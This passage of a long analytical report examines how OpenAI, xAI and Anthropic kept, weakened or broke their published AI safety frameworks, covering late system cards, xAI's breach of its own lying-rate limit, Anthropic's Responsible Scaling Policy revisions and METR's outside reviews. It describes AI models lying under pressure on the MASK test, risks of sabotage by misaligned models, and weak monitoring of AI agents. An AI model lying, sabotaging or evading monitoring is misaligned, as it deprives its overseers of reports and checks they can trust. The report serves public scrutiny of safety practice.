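The reasoning behind it is sensible enough. If anyone can get help with a bioweapon from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model stop fewer attackers but still inconvenience legitimate biologists. However, the second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because once one dangerous model is available, another adds less risk. The fourth ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the most careless company in the industry, though OpenAI's must be stronger. Only the public acknowledgement is easy for outsiders to check.

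OpenAI may also be able to avoid the conditions. In a separate passage on ordinary reviews, it lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the things the advisory group weighs when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. That passage does not require OpenAI to tell the public that a rival's release has influenced the decision. On a strict reading, the four conditions still govern any real lowering of the standard, but the text does not make this clear.

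The revision improved the framework in some respects. Under the old rules, OpenAI would judge a safeguarded model by rerunning the same ability tests on it, which it now calls "flawed". A model can refuse every test question and still produce harmful answers for a determined attacker. OpenAI now has to set out each route to severe harm, the safeguard against it, and how well that safeguard works. Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the changes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He was "moderately worried" about where the thresholds were set, above all in cybersecurity, because that is the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against a misbehaving model. In 2026 critics accused OpenAI of breaking that rule.

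### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

In the revised framework, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead with "major deployments". In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for six earlier products.

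One of the six was Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, which OpenAI had released that February. By TIME's count, its system card came out 22 days late, the same delay as for Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Fortune* had already criticised OpenAI for this. OpenAI was therefore citing as good practice a report that most of its readers would have called late. OpenAI may not have meant "with" to mean "on the same day", in which case its promise has the same loophole as Google's.

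GPT-4.1 was not among the six. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), OpenAI said it published no system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When CyberScoop asked for more detail, a spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework.

This defence is fair under the framework's own terms. OpenAI lists o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models, and it released o3 two days after GPT-4.1. A less capable model is much less likely to be the first to cross a threshold. The framework also covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and when it decides that one doesn't, it need not publish the safety report that would let others check that decision.

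An outside critic told CyberScoop that the distinction did not make much sense for a model that OpenAI advertised as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model with businesses. He expected many of those businesses to upgrade. System cards are useful for more than warning of catastrophe. A business choosing a model wants to know how easily people can trick it, whether or not it is the most capable on the market. The White House commitments don't settle the matter, because they leave open which "frontier" counts.

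In May 2025 OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page of test results that it said it would update over time. The hub looks like a response to the previous month's complaints about GPT-4.1, but the timing is weak evidence, and OpenAI could equally have planned it for other reasons. The hub covered everyday safety, such as whether a model produces harmful content, makes things up or falls for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards). It was only a partial answer to the complaints because it lacked the results on dangerous abilities and the explanation of the decision to release that OpenAI promises in its framework. OpenAI opened the hub without accepting that GPT-4.1 had needed a system card.

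### xAI misses its own deadline

In the Seoul commitments, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. On 10 February it published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft would apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model xAI had already built or was building. Most of its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, listed xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral AI among the majority of signatories that had not fully kept their Seoul commitments.

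xAI also wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". When 10 May came and went, The Midas Project pointed it out, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the missed date within days. xAI had put out another copy of the draft dated 20 February, so one could argue for 20 May. It missed that as well.

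### Grok 4

Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it "better than Ph.D. level" in everything, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nobody in the hour-long demonstration mentioned that an earlier Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published no system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company did not answer when asked whether one existed.

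The most prominent objections came from researchers at rival companies. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish such documents, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* (2025) reported. Both men had an interest in criticising a competitor, but Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases. He said those companies at least tested for safety and wrote down what they found.

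The only defence came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He denied that xAI had done no testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but gave no results. This was a weaker version of Google's reply in April, which also said that a report was coming.

Marks was wise to frame his complaint as xAI breaking with "industry best practices". Nolan cited the Seoul commitments, but these were no more useful here than against Google's late model card. xAI's own draft listed benchmark results among the things it "may publish", and it covered only models not yet in development in February, which may or may not have included Grok 4. The clearest broken promises were the missing framework and the missed date, while critics of the missing card could appeal to little besides custom.

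### What xAI published in August

On 20 August, 42 days after the launch, xAI released both the final framework and a model card for Grok 4. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a lower bar for catastrophe than OpenAI's, since it focuses on events with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It also describes filters that block help with five critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons, which xAI worked out with outside specialists. For a model to be fit for release, it has two numerical rules:

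- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry.
- It must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

The draft had suggested score limits for many more tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes scores for six of them. The scores given here are for the version sold to developers.

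| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's score | Limit in the final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 15% | 60% | None |
| Errors in biology protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% | None |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% | None |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% | None |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% | None |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | under 50% | 43% | under 50% |

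xAI kept the one limit that Grok 4 met. This looks bad, but the comparison is not quite fair. xAI took the safeguards off for the five tests of ability, and the draft does not make clear whether its limits applied before or after safeguards. It is also reasonable to let a model know a lot of biology if the safeguards work. Still, xAI never explained why the other limits had gone.

xAI also softened other wording. In the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's scores stayed within the stated limits, and the final version has no such sentence. xAI's February statement that it "would take steps" to stop an imminent disaster became "may take steps" in August.

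xAI was franker in the model card than in its framework. It reported that Grok 4's knowledge of biology significantly exceeded that of human experts, and that it relied on filters and written instructions to the model to prevent its misuse. With these in place, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly criminal requests, though it carried out 14% of harmful tasks on a test of AI agents. But the card describes the safeguards in August, so readers cannot tell from it what protections, if any, Grok 4 had on 9 July.

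Stein-Perlman thought xAI's model had no safeguards that mattered. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), he wrote that after the model card came out, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it stopped soon afterwards. His quick test was not a proper study, but a model with the refusal rates xAI had published should not have answered such a plain request.

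He also noticed that within two days xAI had deleted a paragraph from the card without saying so, and that the card still gave 20 August as its last update. The paragraph described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. Google's critics had spent months trying to learn whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same information that xAI had published about its own model and then removed.

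### A broken rule within a week

On 26 August xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a model for programmers. The model's lying rate on MASK was 71.9%, above the 50% limit xAI had set six days earlier. xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It argued that the result was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks. It also did not report whether the model met the rule about restricted questions.

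Stein-Perlman added the breach to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and observed that the limit makes no exception for coding models. That is true of the sentence setting the limit, but elsewhere the framework allows that for some types of release the benefits may outweigh the risk shown by one benchmark. xAI would have had at least an arguable case if it had cited that passage and explained the benefits. It did not, and outsiders had to find the benchmark result themselves.

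The rule xAI broke was hardly worth having. One MASK item has the model play a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, whom a tourist asks about living woolly mammoths. The model counts as lying if its answer to the tourist contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Stein-Perlman thinks this has almost nothing to do with whether a model would secretly pursue goals of its own, and that a model that did so would probably behave well on the test anyway. He also thinks the 50% limit is absurdly lax, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Even so, breaking the rule this quickly suggests that xAI didn't take the document very seriously.

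*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew, 2025) brought the breach to a wider audience the week California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told Drew that xAI was "violating the safety policy, and trying to do so quietly".

### Whether a weak reputation loosens a promise

In 2025 the Seoul commitments constrained xAI less than they did OpenAI. OpenAI had a working framework more than a year before xAI had a final one. OpenAI's latest card came 22 days after release, while Grok 4's came 42 days after. When critics complained, OpenAI usually gave a reason, even if it was weak, while xAI mostly didn't respond. Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied to his criticisms.

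Reputation probably explains part of this, since a missing report does little harm to a company when people expect little of it. But two companies are a tiny sample, and they differ in other ways. xAI was younger and, by Stein-Perlman's account, had only a few people working on safety. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, while xAI did publish one for Grok 4.

The wording of the promises matters at least as much. xAI's draft committed the company to so little that Grok 4's critics had to appeal to other companies' practices. Once xAI set a 50% limit on lying, a blogger could show within days that the company had broken its own rule. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, is more sensible than xAI's limit, but an outsider would find it far harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

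It is unclear why xAI published anything in August. It may have been responding to the criticism in July, or to the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, which began to apply on 2 August. xAI wrote that its card covered the versions available "including in the EU". Legal duties clearly influenced its next framework. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, opens by stating that it complies with SB 53, which took effect two days later.

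xAI has kept publishing since then. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November, and Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, noted that the reasoning version of that model scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a public changelog, in which the company disclosed five days after the card's first date that it had corrected several results, including the one for MASK. A year earlier it had deleted a government's findings without a word.

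Some of xAI's critics no longer rely on embarrassing the company. As SpaceX, which had bought xAI, prepared to go public, Adler's new group, Guidelight AI Standards, joined The Midas Project and others in a letter about xAI's safety record. According to WIRED, they argued that the record could complicate investors' view of the combined company.

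## Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy

xAI broke a small rule within a week of writing it. Anthropic had made a much bigger promise and kept it on paper for more than two years. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would stop building more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It has revised the policy eight times since. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, it has to hold a model back in only two situations. Many people who believed the original promise say that Anthropic broke it.

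### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2 safeguards. A model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined and planned to define them later.

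Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build them faster than it could meet their safety requirements. It also promised to define each level in advance, so that it would have tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. The pause depended on this promise, because if Anthropic reached ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4, nothing in the policy could make it stop again.

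*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the exceptions in different versions of the policy. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified.

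### The first rewrite

Anthropic released version 2.0 on 15 October 2024. It called the new version more flexible and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the main changes.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
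|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full tests | Three months of improvements to a trained model | Six months | Teams were testing often at the expense of testing well |
| A model that can copy itself and survive unaided | Stricter safeguards | More tests, and faster work on safeguards | Abilities at this level did not call for ASL-3 |
| Method of testing | Tests fixed in advance, with a sixfold safety margin | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests go out of date, and nobody could estimate the margin precisely |
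| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific measures | Results that the safeguards must achieve | Anthropic wanted to adapt as it learned more |

Although some changes loosened the policy, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and began writing reports on models' abilities and safeguards.

It also admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced a test named in the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do, and in one area the tests could not establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged, probably rightly, that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting lapses that outsiders could hardly have found. But it responded to the late tests partly by doubling the time allowed between rounds, and to the missing margin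 by dropping the requirement.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, later said he felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0, with its sharp thresholds and concrete safeguards. He also thought it had been a bad way to set safety policy.

In version 2.0, Anthropic widened the exception for emergencies. This was the change that mattered most later, but the log's entry for that version, which covers only "the most notable changes", omits it. Anthropic now "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause about rivals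 six months later.

### Two changes before the first ASL-3 model

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) dropped the company's promise to define each level in advance. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, so defining a complete next level would add needless complexity.

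This is a fair point, and in the same update Anthropic did add thresholds for abilities beyond those that called for ASL-3. But it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards that a model past those thresholds would need. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had once cited the promise in reply to a critic who said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He said Anthropic had committed to developing, by the time it reached ASL-3, conditions that would halt further scaling.

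Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the company's ASL-3 security standard on 14 May. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect its model weights from a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

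Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 is mainly about large numbers of amateurs getting help with weapons, and that amateurs are more likely to find a universal jailbreak than to steal a model. It added that few employees could steal one anyway. This is plausible, but if even one thief published the weights, anyone could use the model without its safeguards.

The timing was also bad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". He considered it much worse to change a policy silently just before a release than to break commitments openly. Anthropic did record the change and its reasons in its change log, so "silently" is too strong here, though few people read change logs.

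### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Version 2.2 had opened with a promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language and divided its safeguards into those it would put in place whatever other companies did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

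The current version has four thresholds, with a company plan and an industry recommendation for each.

| A model that can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
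| stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security that can stop most state hackers |
| sabotage work in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company | Describe the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that it will not make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
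| automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, and tests of the model's alignment | A strong argument that neither states, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

The gap is widest in the last row, where Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to restrain a company's own chief executive but promises only to work on better security and keep thorough records.

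Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, without explaining why. They guessed that Anthropic no longer expected these risks to lead to a catastrophe.

To explain the main change, Anthropic said in its announcement that it had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but often couldn't. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that stronger models were available by the end.

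Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clear, but they mostly had not. It doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. The research institute RAND calls the top level of protection it defines for model weights "currently not possible", and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic's deeper argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added that the old policy encouraged staff to argue that a model was below a threshold, because admitting otherwise could force the company to stop for years.

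The strength of this argument depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the front. If its models and research make the whole industry safer, losing that position by pausing could make things worse. Some critics replied that a developer is no longer cautious if it moves as fast as incautious ones. Anthropic's argument also has no obvious limit, because there will nearly always be a competitor close enough to justify continuing.

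### When Anthropic would still have to pause

Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research).

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It must then have a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay until it has one or loses its lead.
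2. **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the companies with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic was most worried about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic also does not promise to delay if it cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Karnofsky described these commitments as a signal of intentions and expected them to have little effect, good or bad.

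They also depend on a threshold that is hard to define and that Anthropic has revised twice since February. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress, in a way that looks likely to speed it up further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be 81-fold.

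In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not a sign of that. But the clarification makes the threshold harder to reach, even if AI does most of the research.

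Anthropic had also clarified in April, in version 3.1, that it was free to pause whenever it thought this was right, even if the policy did not require it. Like every other company, it had always had this freedom.

### Whether the old policy was binding

The angriest critics had once defended Anthropic, or had at least taken its staff at their word. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, said he had accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not push AI capabilities forward. By his account, employees replied "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him. They told him that this policy was different and that he should hold the company to it.

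Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed for revision. He had expected big changes, because nobody had written a policy like this before and first attempts are usually bad. In 2023 he had worked on the general idea with METR, whose published proposal suggested an exception for companies with reckless competitors. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding vow. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises.

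The text of version 1.0 supports the critics. It says "We commit to pause" and makes an exception only for a near-apocalyptic emergency, so employees who described the policy as a commitment to pause in 2023 were right. Anthropic could amend the policy, but readers could reasonably expect amendments to improve the safeguards rather than remove the pause. Mowshowitz points out that version 1.0 also set a much higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic eventually applied.

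Karnofsky's case is stronger from October 2024, when the exception for rivals made the whole promise conditional. Williams and Freund make this point too. Anyone who still treated the policy as unconditional had missed a clause, although Anthropic had done little to draw attention to it.

Even so, version 3.0 loosens the policy more than using the exception would have. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic could lower its strict safeguards only if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would also have had to admit that the overall risk was serious. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it used to require, unless it has a clear lead.

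Thomas recalled that Anthropic staff were openly discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published version 2.2 four months later, and it still began with the words "a public commitment". According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the change only shortly before it came out, so Anthropic had not secretly made the decision in advance. But outsiders were relying on a promise that its own staff were already thinking of replacing.

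Anthropic did not violate its policy in February 2026. It changed the rules through its own procedure, before any model made the decision unavoidable, and explained why. But it did break a promise in the ordinary sense, because it had told people what it would do in a difficult situation and withdrew that commitment as the situation came closer. Thomas came close to saying so when he wrote that Anthropic's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, that this "reflected pretty poor judgement", and that he was among those at fault.

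Hubinger said in his defense that he had claimed only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is technically consistent with what he wrote, but a critic who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will actually do.

### What the change did to trust

Mowshowitz did not think Anthropic should have paused just because it once said it would. He thought that if the company was never going to keep its word, admitting this early was right, and much better than admitting it on the day of a dangerous release. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable. They complained that a company may still owe something for having made a promise, even when it is right to break it.

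Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the stronger reading to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict laws. Thomas conceded that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about laws, arguing that the company had hoped voluntary rules would become legal ones. Some did, when governments later passed laws requiring frameworks, including California's SB 53.

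Mowshowitz also saw the change as part of a pattern in which Anthropic gave people the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI, then pushed it, pointed to the RSP as the real safeguard, and then changed the RSP. He concluded that people should treat everything in version 3.0 as a statement of intent, and that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed". Thomas replied that Anthropic does follow its published policies while they are in force, and that people should criticise it loudly if it doesn't.

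Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagreed less than it seems. A rule that a company can change at any time still constrains it until then, and the company faces anger if it changes the rule. Mowshowitz called that anger the enforcement mechanism, so he objected when Karnofsky treated the angry reaction as further evidence that hard commitments were a mistake.

The old policy had an effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests to meet the ASL-3 standard, and Karnofsky doubts it would have done as well without something like the RSP. The filters needed help from teams across the company that had other priorities, and the policy gave those teams a reason to cooperate.

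Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could leave its promise to pause in place and actually pause, which they considered unlikely. It could leave the promise in place and use the exception for rivals when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more transparency instead, which they considered best.

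They were still seriously worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency. They also worried that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation, if the problem really is that no company can act alone.

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic offered two new documents in place of the pause. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, some with target dates. The goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic says it will openly grade its own progress. The Risk Report comes out every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. In it, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain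 why the benefits justify that risk.

In one respect, the Roadmap makes it easier to hold Anthropic to account than the old ASL-4 standard did. Outsiders could not have shown that Anthropic had failed to meet ASL-4, because it had not written the standard, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that it has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. In October, it announced that it had finished the work on the 6th, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters from April to September.

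The weakness is that Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. One early goal was to launch some ambitious security projects. Anthropic had done so by April, but launching a project is much easier than finishing one. The company says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it is going to miss it. If it did so anyway, the archive would at least show the change.

According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

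Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he went through disclosures that Anthropic could have kept private. For example, the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions.

These disclosures show how the grounds for criticizing Anthropic have changed. Under the old policy, critics could have said that a gap in the filters broke the ASL-3 standard. They can say much the same now, because Anthropic still promises to maintain those filters. But the current policy also says that Anthropic will either keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report any deviations. Anthropic therefore keeps this second commitment when it finds and publishes a lapse, which gives critics more information than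 before but less to accuse it of.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers could make up for some of this. Anthropic has to use them only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, gained the power to request reviews in April 2026. Anthropic had already tried outside review before then. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published METR's review alongside it.

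The first reviews of 2026 led Anthropic to revise its documents. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to publish something close to it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* then said that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR again expected changes to the public version. These concessions changed how Anthropic described the risk, but not what it did about it.

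The most important review, published on 20 October, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

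They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence. This kind of agreement is worrying because models quickly become more capable, and the main reason for thinking the risk low will then disappear.

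METR based its review only on the internal version of the report and described its own effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which altered its conclusions. In the RSP, however, Anthropic promises that formal reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic could say that this review was voluntary, so the rule did not apply, but it would still be better to give every reviewer the same freedom.

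Anthropic had begun to change the terms by then. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It said it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, gives the details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September, so the announcement was not a response to the review.

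The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the public could not have known that AI might already have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

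Anthropic's policy also uses a doubling of the rate of progress as a test for automated research, so the difference between "not yet" and "plausibly" matters. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed that threshold, its two remaining promises to delay could take effect, and the policy would require outside review of a heavily redacted report. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and it gave the public a more confident answer than it gave its reviewers.

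Anthropic could still make redactions even though it had no veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, but it means outsiders have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

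*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Its reviews have been blunter than one would expect from a captured evaluator. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can publish criticism but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

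### A pause without a promise

In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It was probably the part on automated research, since the Future of Life Institute was criticising Anthropic at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself.

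Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February, but it is narrower because the old promise also covered training.

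In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and proposed laws requiring everyone to take similar steps. He still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a promise to pause, but it has no threshold, no test and no procedure for changing it.

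The pause is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that Anthropic can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. It may also prove Mowshowitz wrong, since he wrote in the spring that he would publicly say he had misjudged Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. It is not yet clear how long this pause will last or what it will cost.

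## California's SB 53 and the complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

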